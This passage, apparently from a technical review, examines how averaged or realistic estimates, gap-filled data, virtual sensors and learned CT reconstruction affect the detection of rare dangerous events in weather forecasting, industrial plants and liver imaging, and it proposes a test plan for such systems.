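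But the peaks often occur at the wrong times. For a fixed truth $x$, the draw has mean $0.8x$ and variance $0.16 + 0.2 = 0.36$, so its chance of exceeding 3 is $\Phi((0.8x - 3)/0.6)$. This chance is 16 percent when the truth is exactly 3, and over all events it averages about 28 percent. Since the draw exceeds 3 as often as the truth does, about 72 percent of its alarms are false. Using the average with a threshold of 2.68 gives the same number of alarms but detects 44 percent of events. Adding randomness restored the number of alarms but made them less informative, as we would expect from the data-processing inequality.

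People who restore blurred or noisy images have studied this choice closely. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) distinguish accuracy, meaning a small difference from the true image, from realism, meaning that nobody could tell the outputs from real images. They prove that beyond a certain point, improving one makes the other worse. The average of all plausible images has the smallest squared error but looks blurred. A single draw from the posterior looks real but has exactly twice the squared error. In the threshold example, the average differs from the truth by $R$, with variance 0.2, and the draw differs from it by $R - R'$, with variance 0.4.

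Blau and Michaeli also compared 16 methods for enlarging images. The most realistic had typical errors nearly $\sqrt{2}$ times those of the most accurate, or nearly twice the squared error.

Realism does not always cost that much if it only means matching the overall distribution. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives a formula that Freirich and colleagues derived in 2021:

$$D(P) = D^* + \left(\max\{P^* - P,\, 0\}\right)^2$$

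Here $D^*$ is the smallest possible squared error, $P^*$ is the distance between the distribution of the average estimates and that of real images, and $P$ is the distance the designer will accept. In the threshold example $D^*$ is 0.2 and $P^*$ is $1 - 0.894 = 0.106$, so a perfect match ($P = 0$) raises the squared error by only 0.011. Dividing every average estimate by 0.894 produces this match, and an alarm at 3 on the rescaled signal is the same as the 2.68 threshold in the table.

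Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, use a stricter definition of perfect realism, in which the outputs must have the right distribution for each set of measurements. They prove that perfect realism at least doubles the uncertainty that the measurements leave. In their example with normal distributions, the uncertainty exactly doubles. In experiments on filling in missing parts of images, the more realistic methods also produced more hallucinations. They suggest that practitioners may want to put safety ahead of visual quality.

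A comparison of weather models shows a similar split between misses and false alarms. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three AI models against a leading European physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. Training on squared or absolute error pushes AI models towards a central value, while the physics-based model produces one possible course of the weather. The AI models predicted too few extremes, and most of their error on extremes came from misses, whereas the physics-based model predicted extremes more often and its error came mostly from false alarms.

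Realism can still help if nobody adjusts the threshold. In *Improving Post-Processing for Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Deep Learning* (2025), the best model for rain above 50 mm in six hours was one trained partly to make its rainfall maps hard to distinguish from real ones. GraphCast, an averaging AI model, did worst. This fits the table, where the draw catches more events than the average when both alarms are set at 3. But the rainfall models differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to realism.

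Testing a model only on real emergencies can hide its false alarms. Biegert and colleagues show that the squared error on extreme events alone is smallest for a model that predicts the average extreme event, however unlikely an extreme is. In the threshold example, a program that always reported 3.28 would have a mean squared error of 0.07 on the dangerous readings, compared with 0.59 for the correct average estimate, but it would sound the alarm all the time. Any test of an estimated signal therefore needs to include ordinary periods as well as dangerous ones.

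### Passing the monitor a probability

Neither the average nor a single draw answers the question that an alarm depends on, which is how likely it is that the true value exceeds the limit. A model that knows the spread of its errors can calculate this. Baggio and Muzy (2026), in *Forecasting rare exceedance events*, analyse the same arrangement of a normal signal plus normal noise. With an average estimate $M$, a limit of 3 and an error standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability is

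$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{M - 3}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{0.2} = 0.447$. An estimate of 3 means a 50 percent chance of danger, an estimate of 2.68 means 24 percent, and an estimate of 2 means 1.3 percent.

The choice of cut-off then becomes a question about costs. If the alarm sounds, the expected cost is $(1 - p)$ times the cost of a false alarm. If it doesn't, the expected cost is $p$ times the cost of a miss. The alarm should therefore sound when

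$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1 percent, which is close to the threshold of 2.0 in the table. Baggio and Muzy mention another common choice, maximising the share of events caught minus the share of normal readings that cause an alarm. This puts the cut-off at the event's overall frequency, here 0.135 percent. It would catch about 99 percent of events, but only 4 percent of its alarms would be true. By the formula that gives the 1 percent cut-off, this choice makes sense only if a miss is about 740 times as bad as a false alarm.

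When $\sigma$ is constant, a cut-off on the probability gives exactly the same alarms as a suitable threshold on the average. The probability does better when $\sigma$ varies. Suppose the average is 2 on two occasions, but $\sigma$ is 0.2 on the first and 1 on the second, perhaps because an input has become noisy. A threshold on the average would give the same result both times, although the chance of exceeding 3 is less than one in a million on the first occasion and 16 percent on the second.

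An uncertainty range is another way to pass on this information. In the example, the 95 percent range is the estimate plus or minus 0.88. Sounding the alarm when the top of the range exceeds 3 is equivalent to using a probability cut-off of 2.5 percent. The range contains the true value 95 percent of the time over all readings, but less often over the dangerous ones. It does so only 76 percent of the time when the true value is exactly 3, and about 71 percent of the time over all readings above 3. In the remaining cases the range is too low, for the same reason that the estimate is.

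Models that produce realistic draws can also estimate $p$, by making many draws for the same inputs and taking the share above the limit. Weather centres call such a set an ensemble. Its size limits how small a risk it can represent. If the true chance is 1.3 percent, an ensemble of 64 will contain no draw above the limit about 44 percent of the time, and the displayed risk will be zero. Agreement among draws is also weaker evidence than agreement among independent sensors, because all the draws come from the same inputs and the same prior.

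For rare events, it is usually better to train a model on the measured values than on yes-or-no labels. Of a million readings in the example, only 1,350 would be labelled "dangerous", but all million help determine how the quantity depends on the inputs. Baggio and Muzy show mathematically that the advantage grows as events become rarer, and they found the same pattern for strong wind and heavy rain in south-eastern France. The mathematical result assumes that the model has the right shape of distribution. The pattern appears somewhat robust, since it held even though the weather data did not fit the assumptions exactly, but three years of data are too few to establish that it holds for the most extreme events.

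### When the probability is unreliable

A probability calculated from the wrong spread can be badly wrong even if the estimate is good. Suppose engineers measured the spread $\sigma$ as 0.447 when the plant was new, and ageing equipment has since raised it to 0.6. With an estimate of 2, the model still gives a 1.3 percent chance of exceeding 3, but the true chance is 4.8 percent. If the alarm cut-off is 2 percent, the monitor would fail to raise an alarm when it should.

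The error is much larger when a fault changes the quantity but not the inputs. In the bearing example, the model estimates 70 °C while the bearing heats to 95 °C. If the model's errors in normal operation have a standard deviation of 3 °C, the formula puts the chance of exceeding 90 °C below one in ten billion. That figure assumes the lubrication is working. To be useful for safety, the probability has to include the chance of faults such as lubrication failure, which normally comes from maintenance records and not from the model.

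A model's estimate can also fail to account for the fact that a reading is missing. In the previous section's gas-sensor example, a model trained on the hours with readings would estimate a 0.5 percent chance of danger during every gap, when the true chance is 34 percent. The model might still look perfectly calibrated if tested only on hours with readings.

Calibration means that events given a probability of 1 percent happen 1 percent of the time. Checking this for rare events takes a lot of data, because 1,000 such predictions should include only about ten events. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with a physics-based one over a whole year of global weather. For two-day forecasts of heat far beyond previous records, they divided the average forecast probability by the observed frequency. The ratio was 8.31 for the physics-based ensemble and between 0.64 and 2.52 for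 the AI ones. But the calculation used only 28 exceedances, some of which may belong to the same heatwave. Even a ratio of 1 would not prove good calibration, because probabilities that are too high in some places can cancel out others that are too low.

The number of heat records also depends on the reference measurement. In one standard reconstruction of the 2022 weather, 5,129 readings exceeded the historical heat limits, and in another, 3,514 did. The limits came from the first reconstruction, so part of the physics-based ensemble's excess may come from a mismatch between the two climates rather than poor forecasting.

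In the two-tank example, even unlimited readings from the existing sensor would not show how the 10 units are split between the tanks. If every split is equally likely, the probability that one tank is above the alarm limit of 8 is 40 percent, because this happens whenever the first tank holds more than 8 or less than 2. If the first tank's contents instead follow a normal distribution around 5 with a standard deviation of 1, the probability is 0.27 percent. Both priors fit every reading of the total equally well. When the answer depends this much on the prior, the range consistent with the measurements is more useful than a probability. Here each tank could hold anything from 0 to 10 units, which includes levels above the limit, so someone should go and check the tanks.

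## Testing gap-filling and virtual sensors in industrial plants

Engineers can show that a model will miss an event by analyzing its inputs. But when the inputs carry some information about the danger, engineers have to test the model with deliberately removed or corrupted data to find out how well it will do. In a removal test, they delete some of the data from recordings of known faults, fill the gap and run the alarm on the result. In a corruption test, they keep the record complete but add an error to one of a virtual sensor's inputs to see how far the estimate moves.

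The usual accuracy test for gap-filling methods, which Fan describes, deletes values from a complete dataset and measures how far the filled-in values are from the deleted ones. If dangerous events fill 1 percent of hours, only about one in a hundred randomly placed one-hour gaps will fall during an event, so the average error is almost no evidence of safety. A removal test instead places the gaps during faults and checks how well the alarm works.

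### Deleting data during known faults

The alarm should run on three versions of each recording: complete, with a gap left empty, and with that gap filled. Comparing the alarm's results on the complete and filled versions shows how much the outage still degrades its performance after filling. Its results on the filled and empty versions show whether filling the gap is better than leaving it empty.

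The bearing from the first section normally runs at about 70 °C and has an alarm at 90 °C. In this example, its lubrication fails for a few minutes, and the temperature climbs to 78 °C before the sensor drops out. It reaches 95 °C during the gap and is back down to 79 °C when the sensor returns. The complete record would trigger the alarm, but the alarm doesn't sound when a gap-filling model replaces the missing readings with values in the mid-70s.

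The model does this because of how engineers usually train it. The training data come almost entirely from normal operation, and the training minimises squared error, so the model learns the average normal value given the readings that survive:

$$E[X_{\text{normal}} \mid \text{surviving readings}]$$

If half of all climbs to 78 °C are harmless and settle at 75 °C, and the other half are lubrication failures that reach 95 °C, the average of 85 °C understates the failures and is too low to trigger the alarm. A model trained only on normal operation has no examples of those failures, so it estimates 75 °C.

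Gap-filling can also cause false alarms. On a cold night the same bearing might run steadily at 66 °C. If the sensor drops out and the model inserts a typical 70 °C, the signal jumps by 4 degrees at the start of the gap and falls by 4 at the end. An alarm triggered by sudden changes of more than 3 degrees would sound twice. Park, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Impute, Detect*, use the term "imputation bias" both for making abnormal periods look normal and for making the edges of gaps look abnormal.

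Filling gaps can improve detection despite imputation bias. Fan describes the same tendency to make faults look normal, but also cites a 2019 study in which Zemicheal and Dietterich found that imputation helped several anomaly detectors on incomplete data. Both can be true because many detectors need a value for every sensor, and a harmless value for the missing one lets them use the others.

### What the gap-filling experiments found

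Park and colleagues tested this on recordings from computer servers and two NASA spacecraft missions. These systems pose a similar problem to industrial plants, with many channels and occasional labelled faults. The researchers cut each recording into windows of 100 time steps, deleted a continuous block covering 40 percent of each window, and ran an anomaly detector with and without filling the gaps.

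They scored every time step separately. Recall ($R$) is the share of abnormal steps that the detector flags, and precision ($P$) is the share of flagged steps that are abnormal. F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$.

On one server, filling gaps with TIMBA gave a recall of 0.822 but a precision of only 0.332, so about two in three flagged steps were false alarms. The F1 score was lower than when the gaps were left unfilled. Park and colleagues attribute this to abrupt edges around TIMBA's smooth fillings. Two other gap-fillers, CSDI and iTransformer, improved detection substantially, although they too were trained only to reconstruct data accurately.

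The researchers' own method, TADR, did best, with an F1 0.338 higher than without filling. Half of its training examples contain an artificial anomaly, a short burst of strong noise. TADR trains the gap-filler to raise a fixed detector's score on those examples and leave the score unchanged on normal ones. In a separate comparison with slightly smoothed scoring, the same gap-filler reached an F1 of 0.31 when trained on squared error alone and 0.77 with the full method.

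F1 hides a choice that matters to a plant. The detection and false-alarm rates for this server, which had 2,694 abnormal steps and 25,785 normal ones, give these approximate counts:

| Gap treatment | Abnormal steps caught | Normal steps flagged | Flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfilled | 920 (34%) | 700 (2.7%) | 57% |
| CSDI | 1,980 (73%) | 1,440 (5.6%) | 58% |
| TADR | 2,100 (78%) | 950 (3.7%) | 69% |

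CSDI doubled both the detections and the false alarms. The extra false alarms are worth accepting to catch a toxic gas leak, but perhaps not to catch a minor fault. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the threshold that gave each method its best F1, whereas a plant has to set its threshold before the fault happens.

TADR helped less, or not at all, in some other tests. Across all the servers in the same dataset, its gain fell to about 0.1, and CSDI did nearly as well. On the spacecraft data, TADR scored slightly worse than no filling, probably because only one channel in each dataset is a continuous sensor reading and the rest are on-off commands. It also gave no gain on a second server dataset, where the detector already caught 88 percent of abnormal steps despite the gaps. It didn't help a detector called Anomaly Transformer either, which doesn't score windows by reconstruction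 error.

A real outage would be harder to handle than the gaps in this experiment because it deletes the same readings from every window. In the experiment, neighbouring windows overlapped and each had its own random gap, so every abnormal step remained visible in at least a quarter of the windows that covered it. Park and colleagues make no claim about events that no window records. When they scored each step only once to remove the benefit of overlap, most of the gain remained. But the gain shrank steadily as they withheld other channels, from 0.356 with all 38 to a statistically insignificant 0.050 with three. The recovered evidence therefore came largely from sensors that were still working, as we would expect from the data-processing inequality.

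A removal test should delete every channel that a single failure would take out, such as all the sensors that share a cable, cabinet or power supply. If the test deletes only one channel and leaves its neighbours, the gap-filler will perform better in the test than it would in a power cut.

A good detection score does not show that the filled-in values are accurate, either. TADR builds its output in a series of refinement steps. When Park and colleagues cut the number of steps from fifty to two, TADR's mean squared error on readings that had never been missing rose from about 2 to 63, but F1 fell only from 0.71 to 0.70. An alarm program might still be able to use such a signal, but an operator should not treat it as a temperature reading.

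### Testing under live conditions

A live alarm cannot use readings from after the gap, so the gap-filler should not have them in a test either. When Hocine and colleagues tested a model called PriSTI on air-quality data from Beijing, its mean error was 9 with later readings and 75 without them. They had not retrained it for live use, and retraining might lower the second figure. Their own system, designed for live data, had an error of 16.

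The test should also include any rules that check or correct the filled-in values. Hocine and colleagues' system compares each estimate with limits set by the user and replaces an implausible one with a weighted average of neighbouring sensors, leaving out neighbours whose own readings break the limits. In their wildfire example, a nearby sensor reads 74 °C. If the user had set the limit at 60 °C, the system would drop the one reading that reveals the fire and average the rest, which would introduce imputation bias. The system lets operators keep an unusual value as a real event, so the test should include how they use that option.

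Virtual sensors can become more accurate without improving the alarms that rely on them. Niggemann and colleagues simulated systems that switch between operating modes and added physical rules to the training of their virtual sensors. With four of every six measurements hidden, the rules reduced the error in estimating the current state by 14 percent, but the share of faults correctly diagnosed did not improve. The diagnosis depends on comparing the estimated state with the model's forecast of normal behaviour, and the rules had made those forecasts worse.

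On a simulated modular production plant, the same researchers' virtual sensors for pump speed identified the right pump in 29 of 30 fault recordings but raised false alarms in two of the six fault-free recordings. Six recordings are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, since two in six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4 to 78 percent. Data from ordinary operation is usually the easiest for a plant to collect, so there is little reason to test so few fault-free recordings.

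### Corrupting the inputs of a virtual sensor

A removal test starts with a known gap, but a virtual sensor can also go wrong when all its inputs are present and one of them is false. Brandt and colleagues built the MuViS-C benchmark to measure this. It has nine datasets from six fields, and in each, a model estimates one quantity from other sensors. The quantities are two kinds of particle pollution in Beijing, heart rate from a wristband, battery charge, tyre temperature, the sideways speed of racing cars (three datasets), and a chemical concentration in a simulated plant.

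The benchmark corrupts one input at a time, using ten types of fault at twenty severities from 5 to 100 percent. The chemical plant has 33 inputs, so each model is tested 10 × 33 × 20 = 6,600 times. In the table below, "SD" is the input's standard deviation in normal data. The last column gives the typical error relative to clean data, averaged over models, datasets and severities.

| Fault | At full severity | Error (clean = 1) |
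|---|---|---|
| Soft trimming | Deviations from the mean shrink to 40% | 1.07 |
| Hard trimming | The reading stays at its mean | 1.13 |
| Outliers | About 30% of readings shift by up to 3 SD | 1.19 |
| Growing scale error | Deviations grow to three times their size over the window | 1.29 |
| Curved drift | The error grows slowly, then faster, to 3 SD | 1.45 |
| Scale error | Deviations are three times too large | 1.46 |
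| Noise | Random errors with a spread of 3 SD | 1.55 |
| Steady drift | The error grows evenly to 3 SD | 1.55 |
| Bias | Every reading is 3 SD too high | 1.81 |
| Stuck sensor | The reading stays 3 SD above its mean | 1.92 |

Persistent errors did the most harm. This is a problem for plants because a range check easily catches a large spike but not a steady reading that is wrong by a plausible amount.

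MuViS-C combines the results into three measures. All of them use root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error:

- Mean performance under corruption is the average error over every combination of fault, input and severity.
- Relative performance under corruption divides that average by the model's error on clean data, so 1 means no loss.
- Baseline crossing severity is the lowest severity at which any fault in any input makes the model no better than always guessing the average from the training data.

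The tyre-temperature results show why all three are useful. On clean data, a neural network called ModernTCN had an error of 2.4 degrees, compared with 3.7 for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. A buyer who compared only these errors would choose ModernTCN, but when the data was corrupted, its average error rose to 11.4 degrees, while XGBoost's rose to 4.4. Always guessing the same temperature would give an error of about 8.3 degrees. XGBoost's average was well below that, but each model did worse than constant guessing on at least one fault, even at the lowest severity tested.

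This pattern held more widely. ModernTCN was the most accurate model on clean data in six of the nine datasets, but it had the worst relative score overall, with errors 2.1 times as large under corruption as on clean data. Every model did worse than the constant guess in at least one setting. A fragile model can still be more accurate than the others, though. On heart rate, ModernTCN's error more than doubled under corruption and was still the lowest of any model.

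A low crossing severity can also be misleading. For a stuck sensor, severity determines the value at which the reading sticks, not how badly the sensor has failed. At 5 percent severity, the reading sticks just above its normal average, so the model receives an ordinary value but has lost the input entirely. This probably explains many of the early crossings. Replacing just one input with its average raised ModernTCN's tyre-temperature error to an average of 11.2 degrees across the inputs.

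Six of the nine models for the chemical plant stayed within about 1 percent of their clean error when their inputs were faulty, but the estimates were already poor on clean data. XGBoost's clean error was 76 percent of the error from guessing a constant value, so it explained only about 42 percent of the variance in the concentration. A model that barely responds to its inputs will also barely respond to faults in them, and it will miss most dangerous concentrations. A robustness score is therefore meaningful only alongside a test of how well the model detects dangerous events.

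### When the fault is flagged

Models can handle a failed input much better if the system identifies it. Brandt and colleagues tested a case in which a reliable detector finds the faulty input and the system replaces it with that input's average from the training data. A method called ISensD prepares a model for this by blanking out random sets of inputs during training. With the faulty input replaced, the ISensD model's error was on average 3.4 percent higher than normal, compared with 72 percent higher for the same type of model without this training.

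On clean data, the ISensD model's error was about 27 percent higher than the ordinary model's. Faults raised its error by 3.4 percent when they were flagged and by 48 percent when they were not. The result therefore supports provenance flags and fault detection at least as much as it supports this way of training.

MuViS-C corrupts only one sensor at a time, but heat, vibration or a power fault can affect several at once. It also averages the error over the whole test set, most of which may have nothing to do with danger. A plant can test both cases by corrupting related inputs together and repeating the test on recordings of dangerous events, with the alarm system running.

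### Drift and how plants detect it

Drift is a slow change in a sensor or process that makes a model's estimates wrong. A pressure transmitter may gradually read too high, or a heat exchanger may clog, changing the relationship between flow and temperature. Testing a model only when it is new can't rule out later drift of either kind.

Plants traditionally check instruments by calibrating them. At American nuclear plants, technicians periodically isolate each instrument, sometimes removing it, and put it through a series of known inputs, according to *A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension*, from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. On-line monitoring, the baseline method described earlier, checks instruments while they are running by comparing each reading with the model's estimate. The difference between the two is called the residual.

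*Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment*, which university researchers prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2008, explains how to use residuals to decide when an instrument needs investigation. Engineers set a drift limit and calculate a 95 percent uncertainty range around the residual. If any part of the range crosses the limit, someone has to investigate the instrument. With a limit of 3 percent of the instrument's span and an uncertainty of 1 percent, this happens when the residual reaches 2 percent. If the uncertainty were larger than 3 percent, the method would be useless for that instrument because it would leave no allowance for drift.

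Another approach accumulates evidence over many readings. The sequential probability ratio test divides the probability of the recent residuals under a shifted average by their probability under normal operation. It declares a fault when the ratio exceeds

$$B = \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of a false alarm and $\beta$ is the accepted chance of a miss. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, $B$ is 90. If the residuals are independent and normally distributed, and drift shifts them by one standard deviation, each reading adds 0.5 to the logarithm of the ratio on average. Since $\ln 90 \approx 4.5$, the test needs about nine readings. It can detect a shift that would be hard to see in any single reading, but NRC notes that it doesn't directly account for the model's uncertainty, and that engineers generally use it to monitor processes and not to verify calibration.

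All of these checks require a working instrument. Once a virtual sensor has replaced the instrument, there is no residual, and the plant can detect drift only with an occasional reference measurement, such as a laboratory sample. A standard statistical test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate needs about 31 samples to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a bias half as large as the standard deviation of the estimate's errors. At one sample every eight hours, that takes about ten days.

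### How one faulty input spreads

Suppose three sensors measure the level in the same tank, and a simple model estimates the true level as their average. All three correctly read 50. Then sensor A drifts up to 56, and the estimate becomes 52. A's residual (its reading minus the estimate) is 4, although its error is 6. B and C are still correct but now have residuals of −2. If the drift limit is 1.5, the monitor flags all three sensors.

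NRC's review has names for both effects. Auto-sensitivity is the share of a sensor's own error that appears in its estimate, and cross-sensitivity, or spillover, is the share that appears in the estimates for other sensors. Here both are one third. If a sensor drifts by $\Delta$ and its auto-sensitivity is $S_A$, its residual is

$$r = \Delta\,(1 - S_A)$$

At $S_A = 1$ the estimate follows the fault exactly, the residual stays at zero and the drift is invisible. In the third volume of the review, NRC uses the same relation to calculate the smallest drift that a monitor can detect. If the uncertainty is $U$, the drift must reach

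$$D = \frac{U}{1 - S_A}$$

With an uncertainty of 1 percent, the smallest detectable drift is 1.25 percent at an auto-sensitivity of 0.2 and 5 percent at 0.8. Auto-sensitivity also slows the sequential test. At an auto-sensitivity of 0.5, the estimate follows half of the drift, so the shift in the residuals halves, and a test tuned to the smaller shift needs about four times as many readings.

The models in the review are more complicated than an average, but faults spread through them in a similar way. One type stores sets of past readings from fault-free operation. It estimates what each sensor should read by averaging the stored sets, giving the most weight to those most similar to the current readings. If a temperature sensor drifts upward, the current readings start to resemble past operation at higher power, when pressure and flow were also higher. The model then raises its estimates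 for pressure and flow, so the healthy pressure and flow sensors seem to read too low.

Leaving a sensor out of its own estimate removes its auto-sensitivity but not the spillover. In the tank example, the estimate for A becomes the average of B and C, which is 50, and the residual for A becomes the full 6. But the estimate for B is the average of A and C, or 53, so its residual grows from −2 to −3. Engineers can find the faulty sensor by removing each one from the group in turn. Here, the remaining two agree only when A is removed. This method works only if most of the sensors are sound. If B and C had drifted together, A would look faulty.

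Spillover is most dangerous when the system acts on the estimates. If the model is used only as a baseline for comparison, spillover causes healthy sensors to be flagged too often. But if the system replaces all three flagged readings with their estimates, every value becomes 52, and there are now three wrong values that agree where there was one wrong reading.

The ordinary accuracy figure doesn't show whether a model can detect faults, because it compares estimates with readings from fault-free operation. A model that copied every reading would have a perfect score and never detect a fault. The test needed, described in NRC's review, is to add an artificial drift to one input, record the change in every estimate, and repeat this for each input. For a model with five sensors, each drift gives one auto-sensitivity (for the drifted sensor's own estimate) and four cross-sensitivities (for the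 other estimates). The data should cover the whole operating range, because a model's estimates may stay close to the true values at full power but follow the drift at low power. If the results vary widely, the review recommends averaging only the worst 5 or 10 percent.

The training data also need checking. Stuck values and outliers occur in data from power-plant historians, according to the review. If a sensor had already drifted when the training data were recorded, the model would learn the drift as normal. NRC staff accepted the general concept of on-line monitoring in 2000 but listed 14 requirements that a plant must address before it can calibrate safety instruments less often.

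### Short-term replacement in nuclear plants

*Virtual sensors for robust on-line monitoring (OLM) and diagnostics*, by Tipireddy, Lerchen and Ramuhalli at PNNL, describes the virtual sensor mentioned earlier, which stands in for a faulty one until a nuclear plant can recalibrate it. The virtual sensor uses readings from duplicate and nearby sensors in a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty range with each estimate. In a cooling-water test loop, it predicted the correct values for a faulty sensor, along with their error.

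This shows that short-term replacement can work when nearby instruments carry much the same information. A test loop is much simpler than a reactor, and the result does not establish that the estimate would stay accurate during an accident, when nearby sensors might fail too. Ramuhalli (2017) describes the goal as short-term operation with a limited number of failing sensors.

A rough calculation supports the time limit. More than 90 percent of transmitters in nuclear plants stay within their calibration limits for a whole fuel cycle, as noted earlier. If the figure is 90 percent and a virtual sensor has five inputs that drift independently, the chance that at least one input drifts out of limits over an 18-month cycle is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41 percent. Over one month it is about 3 percent, if drift is equally likely at any time.

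*Robust Online Monitoring for Calibration Assessment of Transmitters and Instrumentation* (Ramuhalli, Coble and Shumaker, 2017) also raises the possibility of using estimates to correct a drifting sensor in real time. This would keep the instrument in service, but unlike replacement, it could remove the evidence of a real process change that the sensor had measured correctly. A plant that tries this should store the uncorrected reading and keep an alarm on it.

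### A test plan

The test plan starts with a list of the dangerous events the alarm must catch. For each event, engineers write down how soon the alarm must sound and how many false alarms the operators can handle. They also fix the alarm threshold before testing. If an event would not change any of the model's inputs, the estimate fails for that event without further testing.

| Test | Faults | Severities | Result that rules out use |
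|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Gaps over the start, the peak and the whole of each event, in all channels that could fail together | A typical outage and the longest one the plant would allow | The alarm misses an event, or sounds too late, and no other alarm covers it |
| Comparison with an empty gap | The same gaps, unfilled, with a rule for missing data | The same | Filling the gap catches fewer events for the same number of false alarms |
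| Corruption | Bias, drift, noise, scale errors and stuck readings, in each input and in inputs with a common cause of failure | From the calibration tolerance to the end of the instrument's range | An undetected input fault hides an event |
| Ordinary operation | The same gaps and input faults, with no dangerous event | The same | More false alarms than the operators can handle |
| Drift | A slow change in each input and in the process | Up to the smallest change that would hide an event | The plant's checks would not find the drift before it reached that size |

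Standard deviations are a suitable unit for the size of input errors in a benchmark that covers many fields, but a plant can choose error sizes based on its own alarm limit. If a dangerous event normally raises an estimated temperature to 93 °C and the limit is 90 °C, any input error that lowers the estimate by 3 degrees or more will prevent the alarm. The test should include input errors just below and just above the size that causes this, even if they look trivial compared with the sensor's range.

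A test with few events can't establish a very low miss rate. If the alarm catches all 30 events in a test, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that it is below 1 percent takes about 300 events without a miss. Few plants have that many recorded faults, so most will need to simulate some. The simulation should reproduce the recorded faults before anyone relies on it.

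If an estimate fails a test, the plant should not use it to detect the kinds of events it missed. The estimate may still be good enough for process control or a different alarm, subject to any legal limits on substituting estimates for measurements. The plant should repeat the tests whenever it retrains the model, replaces an input sensor or changes how it runs the process.

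## Checking reconstructed medical images for lost and invented findings

In a hospital, the monitor is often a radiologist, who looks for signs of disease in an image that software has computed from a scanner's raw data. The radiologist will miss a lesion that the image fails to show and may raise a false alarm over a structure that the software invented. Researchers can test such images much as engineers test gap-filling, by scanning the same patients with more and with less data and counting how many lesions radiologists still find.

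### From raw data to an image

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many directions and measures how much of each beam comes out the other side. Each reading depends on all the tissue along one line, just as the shared sensor in the two-tank example measured only a total. The classic method, filtered back projection, filters the readings to prevent blurring and spreads each one back along its line, so the image builds up where the lines cross. Iterative reconstruction, which many hospitals now use, repeatedly adjusts the image until it agrees with a model of the noise.

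An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies. Each reading gives the strength of one pattern of stripes with a particular spacing and direction, and the inverse Fourier transform adds these patterns together to form the image. Faster scans skip some readings. If they skip them at regular intervals, shifted copies of the body overlap in the image.

At a lower CT dose, the scanner still takes a reading along every line, but the readings are noisier because fewer X-ray photons reach the detector. The noise is proportional to one over the square root of the dose, so at 36 percent of the original dose it is $1/\sqrt{0.36}$, or 1.67, times as large.

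Learned reconstruction uses a neural network to remove the noise or the overlapping copies. The network's prior comes from the scans it was trained on. *Deep learning CT reconstruction improves liver metastases detection* (Kanan, Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a commercial version, GE HealthCare's TrueFidelity, whose network learned from thousands of high-quality CT datasets. The user can set its strength to low, medium or high. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in imaging diagnosis of liver tumors*, the major manufacturers now sell scanners with some form of learned reconstruction.

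### Lesions lost at lower doses

In *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions at standard-dose and reduced-dose* (2025), Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues scanned 44 patients whose cancer had spread to the liver. Each patient had three scans after a single injection of contrast agent, at average radiation doses of 14.2, 7.8 and 5.1 milligrays (mGy). The team reconstructed every scan twice, once with an iterative method and once with TrueFidelity at high strength. Two radiologists with over 20 years' experience marked lesions without knowing the dose or the reconstruction method. A third used the patients' earlier and later scans to decide which lesions were real.

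The table shows how many lesions at least one radiologist found, out of the 233 that measured 10 mm or less across. Noise is the variation in brightness within the liver, measured in Hounsfield units, the standard CT scale.

| Dose | Found, iterative | Found, learned | Noise, iterative | Noise, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.2 mGy | 185 (79.4%) | 184 (79.0%) | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 7.8 mGy | 130 (55.8%) | 128 (54.9%) | 13.5 | 8.1 |
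| 5.1 mGy | 102 (43.8%) | 105 (45.1%) | 15.4 | 8.8 |

The radiologists found 80 fewer small lesions on the learned images at the lowest dose than on the iterative images at the full dose, even though the learned images were less noisy. They found 16 of the 64 lesions up to 5 mm, down from 43. For lesions over 10 mm, detection fell only from 90.4 to 87.0 percent, which could be due to chance. The number of false marks barely changed (25 and 20), so the radiologists' reports would not have shown that they were missing more lesions.

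The design may exaggerate the loss. The reduced-dose scans came slightly later, when the liver was about 5 percent less bright, which makes dark lesions harder to see. The third radiologist also used the standard-dose scans to decide which lesions were real, so lesions visible on those scans were more likely to count. But neither problem explains the drop between the two reduced doses. The team varied the order of those two scans, the liver was almost equally bright in both, and the radiologists found 23 fewer small lesions on the learned images at the lower dose than at the higher one.

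A short calculation shows why small lesions disappear first. Suppose a lesion covers $n$ pixels and differs in brightness from the surrounding liver by $c$, and each pixel has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaging over the lesion reduces the noise to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the lesion stands out from the noise by a factor of

$$d = \frac{c\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}$$

A 5 mm lesion covers a quarter of the area of a 10 mm one, so its $d$ is half as large. If the values are 3 and 6 at full dose, they fall to 1.8 and 3.6 at 36 percent of the dose. A radiologist who needs a $d$ of about 3 to see a lesion could then still see the larger one but not the smaller one.

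Smoothing the image doesn't bring the small lesion back. If software averages each block of four pixels, the noise halves and the image looks much cleaner. But the lesion now covers only $n/4$ independent blocks, so

$$d = \frac{c\sqrt{n/4}}{\sigma/2} = \frac{c\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}$$

which is the same as before. A network smooths more selectively than this, but it can't add information about the present patient either. Low noise in a processed image is therefore no evidence that the scan collected enough data.

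### Why other trials found no loss, or a gain

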